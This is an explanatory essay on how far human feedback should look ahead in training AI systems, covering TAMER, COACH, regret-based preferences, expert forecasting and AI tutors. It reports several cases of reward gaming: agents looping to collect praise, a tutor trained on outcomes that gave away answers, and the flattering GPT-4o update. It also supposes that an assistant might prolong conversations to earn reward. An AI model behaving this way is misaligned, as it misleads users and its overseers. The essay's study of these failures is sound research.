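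The network learned its foresight from Stockfish's search. Ruoss and colleagues gave the engine 50 milliseconds per move, or about 8,864 days of computing for the largest training set. They also thought a network trained this way was unlikely to play much better than Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, a family of networks that learn by playing themselves, also relies on search during training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search and won all five of its games against a strong amateur, but its training used both tree search and self-play.

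Stockfish can produce 15 billion forecasts because the rules of chess let it simulate moves and compute exactly the positions that result. Someone rating the first step of a six-month research project has no comparable way to check where that step will lead.

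## Do people's ratings already look ahead?

People often rate an action by where they expect it to lead, at least in simple tasks they understand. This may reduce how much capability myopic training loses, because the ratings already reflect some of the later effects that the algorithm ignores.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built a training method called TAMER on this idea in 2008. It lets someone without programming skills train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval while watching it act. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) give the example of a trainer who disapproves of a checkers move because it will cause trouble later, even though it loses no pieces. They conjectured that approval generally reflects what trainers believe about an action's long-term effects. If so, the agent only has to choose the action that will earn the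 most approval right away.

TAMER repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads any signal the trainer has given since its last action, such as +1 or −1.
2. It compares the signal with the approval its model predicted for that action.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the error.
4. It takes the action that the model now expects to earn the most approval.

A TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval, $\hat H(s,a)$, with no term for what comes afterwards. In fast tasks, human reaction time delays the trainer's signal by a fraction of a second, so TAMER shares the signal among the last few actions. This sharing doesn't carry later results back to earlier steps.

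Thomaz and Breazeal had already seen people reward actions in advance. Trainers in their study taught an agent in a simulated kitchen and could tie a reward to a particular object. Of the 18 trainers, 15 gave rewards for empty bowls or trays that the agent was facing but had never touched. From this and from interviews, the researchers concluded that many trainers were rewarding what the agent was about to do.

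### Fast learning and a low ceiling at Tetris

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, where a player stacks falling pieces and scores by completing lines. Knox and colleagues compared its results with those of earlier programs that had learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Mean lines cleared at game 3 | Mean lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
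| Relational reinforcement learning (2004) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration (1996) | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm (2004) | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning (2006) | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Three of the other programs placed pieces at random for their first 100 to 500 games, and TAMER was playing decently before they stopped. But the best of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. Knox and colleagues expected a trainer's knowledge to limit how well a TAMER agent could play. They also noticed that trainers usually had no single policy in mind and accepted anything that seemed good enough.

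The table is a poor measure of how much capability is lost by training only on immediate human feedback, though. The programs used different algorithms and different descriptions of the board, and TAMER trained for three games, while the strongest programs trained for thousands. Even with the score to learn from, relational reinforcement learning never caught up with TAMER.

### Why an agent that saves up praise may never finish

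An agent could also treat a trainer's approval as an ordinary reward and maximise its sum over the whole task. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers had tended to avoid this. Systems that learned from human approval mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning rarely goes below 0.9. One system used 0.99, but it took a step every five milliseconds, so approval one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

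Knox and Stone's explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) starts from people's tendency to give more approval than disapproval. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did this, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the trainers were teaching Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

Suppose that an agent can walk in a circle and earn an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

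$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

If the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the agent stops receiving praise at that point. To get it to stop circling, the trainer would have to give a reward of more than 50 for finishing, and with a discount factor of 1 no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone call this kind of loop a positive circuit. A myopic agent doesn't have this problem, because it steps towards the goal whenever that step has the higher rating.

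Knox and Stone first tested this with recorded approval from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on a task called mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They modelled each person's approval and trained new agents on the models at 15 discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, agents trained on all 19 models got the worst possible result, never reaching the top within 400 steps. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in circuits.

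These people had trained a myopic agent, and they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone recruited 42 people online to train agents live in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each agent had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with seven to ten trainers per setting. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006).

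Trainers adapted their feedback to the agent's discount factor. All those with a fully myopic agent gave mostly approval, while most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly disapproval. One trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But the feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers still contained at least one positive circuit, a loop of behavior that the agent can repeat for a net gain in reward.

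### What far-sighted agents gained

The remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) was to keep the task from ending. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and kept collecting approval, so it no longer lost future approval by finishing. In a continuing task, adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the best policy, so generous ratings should do no harm.

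*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports results for 107 trainers at the same five discount factors. This time, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. The group at 0.99 had the highest share of full successes, though not by a significant margin. This was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent on live human approval.

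Knox and Stone then tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route. They started each agent from ten different squares off the best path, and 18 of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often. They also blocked the usual path just before the goal. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7.

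So myopic agents lost some capability here even though their trainers taught them the route well. A myopic agent learns which moves its trainer likes, but a far-sighted one can also learn that the goal is worth reaching and act on that when the approved moves are no longer possible. The size of the gain is uncertain, because agents with different discount factors may have practiced different amounts on the test squares. All of them also had a complete map of the maze to plan with.

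The gain also depended on recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is possible with 30 squares but not in a large task. When Knox and Stone used an agent that planned mainly around its current position, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that the trainers' generosity was again the cause, because places the agent had already visited had collected praise and looked better than places it had never seen. They recommended myopic learning for practical use at the time and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

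Positive circuits also show that approval isn't an exact measure of an action's advantage. In a maze with no chance events and no discounting, the advantage of a move is $r + V(s') - V(s)$. Around a loop the values cancel, leaving the sum of the rewards. If every move has a reward of −1, ten moves in a circle should add up to −10, but most trainers' approval added up to more than zero around some loop, possibly because people mix a judgement of the move with general encouragement. If the encouragement is the same for every action, it doesn't change which one looks best, so it harms an agent that adds up approval over time but not a myopic one.

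### Approval depends on what the learner usually does

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people rate the same step differently depending on how the learner behaved earlier. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route. Participants gave the first step of that route an average rating of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

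People were apparently judging whether the step improved on the dog's usual behaviour. That improvement is roughly the action's advantage under the learner's current policy $\pi$, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. This would explain why praise often fades as a learner masters an action, because the value of the situation rises until the action is no longer better than usual. It is also consistent with a trainer praising a mediocre action early on and criticising it later.

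MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this reading. It puts the trainer's signal $f_t$ where an ordinary policy-gradient method puts its estimate of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the update. If the signal equals the true advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum of long-run return, even though each update uses one rating for one step. This result is similar to the proof that exact foresight suffices, and it requires just as much of the trainer. To give exact advantages, the trainer would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice trainers have to guess it by watching the learner.

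One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. One of these required the robot to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER lost part of what it had learned about the ball while training on the cylinder. TAMER treats each signal as a target for its prediction, so a weak reward after a burst of strong ones can lower the predicted approval for a good action, whereas in COACH any positive signal makes the action more likely.

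TAMER's other failure was related to the training horizon. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole approach with a single reward. This worked with COACH because its strongest reward also credited earlier actions. With the published settings, an action taken two minutes earlier would still receive about 70% as much credit as the most recent one. This version of COACH was therefore not fully myopic, and its success at this task isn't evidence that short-horizon training is enough.

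### Preferences may express advantage instead of reward

Lambert counts TAMER and COACH among the forerunners of today's preference training, in which people compare two segments of behaviour. Most researchers have assumed that people prefer the segment that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people prefer the one with better decisions. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

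Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. If an agent loses a point per move until it reaches a goal, two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both earn −2, so a rater who counted only reward would be indifferent between them. But the regret is 0 for the first pair and 4 for the second, because the second pair wastes two moves and takes two more to undo.

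Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Learning from the preferences also tended to produce better behaviour under the assumption that they reflect regret. This supports the idea that ratings look ahead, but only for a small world whose rules the participants had been taught.

If preferences do express optimal advantage, a model trained on them learns advantages, even if its designers think it has learned rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can then behave optimally by always picking the action with the highest score, without looking further ahead. This works because the best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. Adding up exact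 advantages would give the same behaviour at any discount factor, because the best possible total is always 0.

However, learned advantages contain errors, and if these make a loop's total greater than zero, there is a positive circuit again. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using learned scores in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which way did better from the loops' totals and whether the task was meant to end.

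### What this implies for chat models

If the score that a chat model learns to maximise is a reward, it is hard to justify ignoring the rest of the conversation. But if the score is an advantage, the model should pick the highest-scoring reply, because the score already includes the reply's expected effect on later turns. In that case, a rater can prefer a clarifying question because they expect it to save trouble later. Knox and colleagues point out that the code is the same under either interpretation.

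If raters already look ahead, the training of chat models might be less short-sighted than its algorithm. But comparisons of single replies can't confirm this, because a rater who thinks about the next five turns and one who just likes the tone can pick the same reply. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the competing models of preference are effectively the same when each decision is a single step.

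The difference would matter if developers added up the same scores over a whole conversation. Preference data set only the differences between scores, so adding a point to every score fits the data equally well. This is harmless for single replies, but over many turns it could determine whether the assistant gains by prolonging the conversation. If a friendly clarifying question scored +0.5 and answering ended the conversation, an assistant trained on the sum might keep asking questions, as in the maze problem.

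### Disputes since 2025

Researchers now widely accept that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central theoretical contribution of work on TAMER, COACH and similar methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating preferences between short segments by comparing their summed rewards, because the results don't match human judgements. Treating feedback as a reward can still work well, and *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites earlier success with it in difficult visual tasks. It also finds that people's standards for live ratings shift during training, so it compares only ratings given close together.

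Researchers also disagree about what behavior raters assume will follow an action. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that optimal advantage assumes every later action is optimal, whereas true regret depends on the policy that actually takes those actions. In the bug example, whether a rater should prefer the failing test or the patch depends on this assumption, because the test is worth writing only if the assistant goes on to use it. Cho and colleagues got better results in simulated robot tasks by recording which policy produced each segment, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how people form their preferences.

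*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires raters to know too much, because they must know or estimate the advantage of every action. It proposes a compromise between summed reward and regret, in which raters need less knowledge of how the world works and can learn some of what they need from the segments they watch.

How far ahead people look also depends on what researchers tell them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge by either summed reward or regret. Showing people the relevant numbers worked for both standards, as did training them to use one. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When people had to apply their training to a new task, one of the two standards didn't carry over, possibly because the process was too tiring. Even the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, and Knox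 and colleagues expected that to be less true where raters have less expertise.

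## How accurately do people judge the long-run worth of a step?

People judge a step well when they can check it immediately, like a line of a mathematical proof. They often do much worse when the step's worth depends on what happens later. When experts predicted which of two ideas in their own area of AI research would work better, they did no better than chance. At Microsoft, only about a third of the product changes that teams thought worth testing improved what they were meant to improve.

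The most useful studies record a judgement before anyone knows the result and then compare the two. Few studies do this, because it is much easier to measure how often raters agree with each other. If two raters choose between two options, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two raters choose between two proposals and each is independently right 80% of the time, they will agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they guess. But 68% agreement doesn't prove 80% accuracy, because two people who always prefer the longer proposal will agree every time, whether or not longer proposals work.

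### Correct steps and useful steps in mathematics

The largest collections of human ratings of single steps come from mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues created the PRM800K dataset by having people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The labels mostly record whether a step is right, but they also reflect a little judgment about where it leads, because labellers could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

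Even experts can disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to find the first mistake in each solution. Three people checked every solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three people gave the same answer, which is partly why the labels on the remaining 3,400 are reliable.

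A correct step doesn't always help. Someone solving $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ can rewrite it as $x^2 = 5x - 6$, which is correct but gets them no closer to the answer. A solution can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a mistake.

Restarts like those in *VinePPO* can estimate whether a step helps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used them in *Math-Shepherd*, counting a step as good if at least one restart reached the right answer. With four restarts per step, these labels matched human labels on 86% of 160 steps from school-level problems. In some of the mismatches, both labels are probably right, because a model can recover from a mistake or get stuck after a correct step.

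So people have done well in mathematics mainly at checking whether steps are correct. In the bug example, the patch and the failing test could both be correct code, and a labeller who checked only for correctness would have no reason to prefer the test.

### Move 37

Go requires more foresight, since a move can look fine and lose the game a hundred moves later. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human professional playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. That estimate is strong evidence that the move was hard to find, but it doesn't show how hard it was to judge.

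In his interview with Lindner, Filan, who follows computer Go, disputed the usual story that top players thought AlphaGo's move was a blunder until the game was over. Lee Sedol was away from the board when it was played, and the video shows him thinking hard about it when he returned. The commentators found it unusual, but Filan thinks they more or less understood it once they saw it. They didn't see why it was the best move, and they remained somewhat sceptical. He guesses that a strong amateur would have rated it low, while a top professional might have rated it high even in March 2016.

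If Filan is right, move 37 is a weaker example of what immediate ratings miss than MONA suggests. He thinks some of the openings that programs introduced are better examples. A player sees an opening move, thinks of an obvious way to punish it, and finds that the program has a good reply. After two or three such attempts, the move no longer looks bad. Filan estimates that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to correct the misjudgement, in a game that typically lasts around 200 moves.

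Professionals also made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs appeared for them to study. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, used a strong program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals played more moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. The study covers the moves people chose rather than how they rated other people's moves, but it suggests that generations of experts shared some mistaken beliefs about what a good move looked like, and that a panel of such experts wouldn't have corrected them.

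### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research is harder to foresee than Go because nobody can play an experiment forward in their head with known rules. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts predict results. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. The 25 experts worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each.

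The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Even when Wen and colleagues looked back at the results and counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, accuracy was 60%.

With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. These pairs may also have been harder than most, since a prediction system that Wen and colleagues built scored 64.4% on them and 77% on the full test set. Still, the system's success means the results were at least partly predictable. The system combined a search of earlier papers with a language model trained on the results of 6,000 other pairs. Without that training, the model did little better than chance.

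Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, about the same as reviewers deciding which papers a conference should accept. Counting each expert's own vote as part of the majority inflates this figure. Five people voting by coin toss would each match the majority 68.75% of the time.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked early ratings by having people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and a short paper. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. Reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Average scores, out of 10, changed like this:

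| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones, but they turned out to be 0.7 points less effective. The 0.7-point difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once, but scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. People with AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94, against 113 for human ideas), which may explain some of the fall. Reviewers thought both groups followed the original ideas about equally faithfully.

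The average ratings of human ideas in the table look accurate, except for the overall score. But a rater can be right about a group of ideas on average without being able to tell the good ones from the bad ones, and training depends on telling them apart. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterward.

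### Agreement about AI safety proposals

AI safety research often has no result that could settle who was right, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement between researchers. It built a test of 92 pairs of safety proposals and estimated that experienced researchers would prefer the same proposal as another researcher in 77% of the pairs, but nobody carried out the proposals to check those preferences.

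The 77% also applies only to pairs of proposals on which agreement was likely. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model. At first, the researchers' preferences matched each other 53% of the time. Each researcher then discussed the scores with a partner and revised them, but agreement with people other than the partner was no better, at 49%. It reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The final test uses only those confident judgements, on pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

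If one proposal in each pair really is better, then whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The raters agreed 53% of the time, so their average accuracy can't be above 76.5%, and it is about 62% if their errors are independent. However, some of the disagreement wasn't about the future. From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% to one person misreading the proposal.

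Language models did worse at predicting the researchers' preferences. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did not differ significantly from chance. So none of the models tested was a good substitute for these researchers, though no one knows how accurate the researchers' own forecasts are.

### Changes to websites

Software companies check their judgement thousands of times a year by showing a proposed change to a random group of users and comparing them with users who don't get it. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that about a third of changes improved the measure they targeted, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. Success is rarer in products that teams have already spent years improving. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives success rates of about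 15% at Bing, 10% at Netflix and 8% for Airbnb's search.

These figures show that approval is a poor guide to success, even over the weeks that such experiments usually last. The teams may still have had foresight. If only one possible change in fifty would help, a team whose picks succeed a third of the time is judging very well.

They also leave out good ideas that nobody tried. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes one that almost went untried. A Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed advertising headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer decided to test it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

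### Is judging easier than producing?

Defenders of myopic training reply that raters don't need to be brilliant, because recognising a good idea is easier than having one. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to write them. When he advises students, he quite often sees a proposal that he would never have thought of but thinks someone should definitely pursue. He concludes that a system trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is, and that feedback from better researchers could improve it further.

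Lindner is probably right that judging a step is easier than producing one. Go players took move 37 seriously, though hardly any of them would have played it. But being easier doesn't make judging accurate. Wen's experts picked winning methods no better than chance, though they might well have been even worse at inventing them. Lindner's feeling that a student's proposal is great is also an early rating. The reviewers in Si's study had a similar feeling about the language model's ideas, and they were mostly wrong.

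A mediocre rater can still be useful. Suppose 20% of an agent's ideas would work, and a rater picks the better-looking of two. If the rater is right 60% of the time when exactly one of them would work, the share of chosen ideas that work rises from 20% to 23%. At 77% accuracy it would be 29%, and with a perfect rater it would be 36%. Training can repeat this choice many times, so small gains can add up, as long as the rater is better than chance on the ideas the agent proposes.

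Raters may soon have to judge choices better than their own. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 language models with 24 human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing for experiments (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models and people saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, but someone giving immediate feedback would have to rate each experiment before it ran. To improve such a model this way, people would need to be better at judging experiments in advance than they are at designing them.

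### Random errors and shared ones

The harm from inaccurate ratings depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater has a 55% chance of correctly saying which of two kinds of step is better. If their errors are independent, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 84% of the time, so training on many ratings can recover a weak signal. But if 55% of raters prefer the worse kind because they share a bias, more ratings only make the system more likely to learn that bias.

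Wen's experts still judged poorly when their answers were pooled. If each had been right 60% of the time independently, a majority of five should have been right 68% of the time, which is outside the plausible range for their result. Either the individual experts were close to guessing or they shared mistakes. At least one mistake was shared, since people often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

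Whether people overrate or underrate a step seems to vary by task. In mathematics, people can usually tell whether a step is right, so the main danger is overrating steps that are correct but useless. Good Go players can judge moves whose consequences they can work out, but they used to underrate some unfamiliar ones. Experts are near chance at choosing between plausible research ideas, and they lean towards ideas that look impressive on paper. Product teams mostly expect too much, though the Bing headline shows they can also overlook a valuable change because it looks trivial.

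Outside Go, then, the errors lean mostly towards overrating, which does a myopically trained system more harm than underrating.

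## Which tasks show their quality only later?

Teaching, software maintenance and advertising can look successful for months before their real results are known. A rater who judges them immediately will sometimes reward work that turns out badly. But training on outcomes isn't automatically better, because a trainer can only use results that arrive before training ends. When the real results come too late, the alternative to human judgement is usually some earlier measurement, which may be a worse guide.

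How much immediate feedback costs therefore depends on how long the result takes to arrive and whether anyone can measure it at all:

| When the result arrives | Examples | What outcome training can use | Cost of immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | A program passes its tests, a search finds the answer | The result itself | Can be large |
| Months or years later | Learning, maintainable software, customer loyalty | Usually an earlier stand-in | Depends on whether the stand-in is better than the rater's forecast |
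| Never in a usable form | Thirty-year policy, the worth of a theory | Nothing | None, compared with outcome training on the same task |

One piece of work can belong in several rows. In the bug example, a test shows within minutes whether the program works, but it may take a year to find out whether the repair made other changes harder. Software can quickly check a proof but not whether the theory was worth developing.

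Waiting for late results is rarely practical. Suppose training takes 500 rounds, and each round needs results from the system that the previous round produced. Waiting one minute for each result would add about eight hours in total, while waiting a week, as with a delayed test for students, would add almost ten years. Testing more students at once gives better data per round but doesn't shorten the wait. Trainers can use old records instead, but these describe what other tutors did.

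### What students like and what they learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and some without AI. Compared with the group without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the protected one. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while those who had used the protected version did about as well as that group.

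The same early measurement can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another. A reward based on practice grades would have correctly favoured the protected chatbot over the ordinary one, but it would also have favoured the ordinary chatbot over no chatbot, which was the wrong choice for learning.

Students can also misjudge how much they have learned. *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared physics lectures with active classes, in which students worked on problems themselves. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. The researchers suggested that students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. A tutor trained on those impressions would learn to lecture, even though students learned less from lectures.

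In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. But not all students have this bias. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024) felt they learned more from active sessions. The researchers thought these students' longer education might have made them better judges of their own learning.

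Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students at the US Air Force Academy into later courses. The Academy assigns students to instructors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Instructors who raised grades in their own introductory course tended to get better student ratings, but their students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. More experienced instructors were worse at raising current grades but better at raising later ones.

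Those introductory grades would ordinarily count as an outcome reward, since they measure performance at the end of a whole course. Yet training on them would have repeated the students' mistake, because the result that matters arrives the year after. A good teacher's judgment from watching the class might have been a better measure of the instructors than the students' opinions or the exam results, although the study didn't test this.

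### AI tutors trained on students' performance

Since 2025, several groups have trained AI tutors on what students can do after receiving help. All three methods below used simulated students in training, and none used a delayed exam as the reward.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the shortest horizon, looking one student reply ahead. For each possible tutor message, one model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly next, and another graded the teaching. The tutor then trained on preferences based on both scores. The researchers left concept mastery and tests after the dialogue to future work.

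Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations. A tutor model talked with a simulated student for up to 16 turns, after which the student tried the problem several times. The share of correct attempts became the reward for all the tutor's messages, with no discounting. If AI judges disapproved of the teaching, a penalty $\lambda$ came off the reward:

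$$r = r_{\text{solved}} - \lambda \cdot [\text{judges reject the conversation}]$$

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to tell students the answer:

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

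The tutor trained without a penalty has the highest outcome score but is probably the worst teacher of the three trained versions. The correction came from AI models that read the complete conversation and judged the teaching itself. This wasn't immediate human feedback, but a person rating each message could also have marked down the ones that gave the answer away.

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) blocked such messages before they reached the simulated student. It also gave the students hidden preferences, such as seeing one step demonstrated or having a claim checked in another way. If a message didn't fit the student's preferences, the student never received it, and the tutor got a short complaint instead. The tutor was rewarded for improving the student's success rate. Training the tutor raised students' accuracy after tutoring from 48.6% to 69.0%, compared with 36% for students without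 tutoring. When the tutor trained only with students who had no preferences, accuracy reached just 52.0%.

This is a large improvement in explaining a problem, but it isn't evidence of lasting learning. The simulated student can still see the conversation when it answers the problem it has just discussed, and its underlying model never changes. People preferred the trained tutor to the original in 79.6% of comparisons, but those judgements were also made early.

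Research on AI tutors rarely measures later learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies, of which 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the studies covered components that nobody claimed would improve learning, so not measuring it wasn't always a flaw. Still, there is almost no direct evidence on whether training a tutor on outcomes improves what people remember later.

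### Code that works and answers that please

Software has a similar problem, even though tests give developers quick results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checkers, and these changes lasted. The researchers found that they contributed to the later slowdown.

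A reward for passing tests wouldn't penalise this complexity, but an experienced reviewer could notice much of it right away. In the bug example, an outcome reward teaches the assistant to start with the failing test, but not to leave the program easy to change. A system trained on test results could therefore be better at fixing bugs than one trained on immediate ratings, but worse at maintaining software.

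Short-term approval caused problems in a product used by hundreds of millions of people when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a follow-up in May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

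OpenAI's account doesn't establish that a longer horizon would have prevented the problem. A reward for users returning the next month might also have encouraged flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while automated evaluations and trials with users looked good. So some people noticed the problem early, and the company gave their judgement too little weight. The update shows that casual approval from users is a poor reward, but not that all immediate human feedback is.

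### When an early signal predicts the late result

Trainers don't have to choose between waiting for years and trusting a first impression if something measurable now predicts what will happen later. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) developed a method for this in *The Surrogate Index*. Let $Y$ be the late result and $S$ a set of early measurements. The method has two steps:

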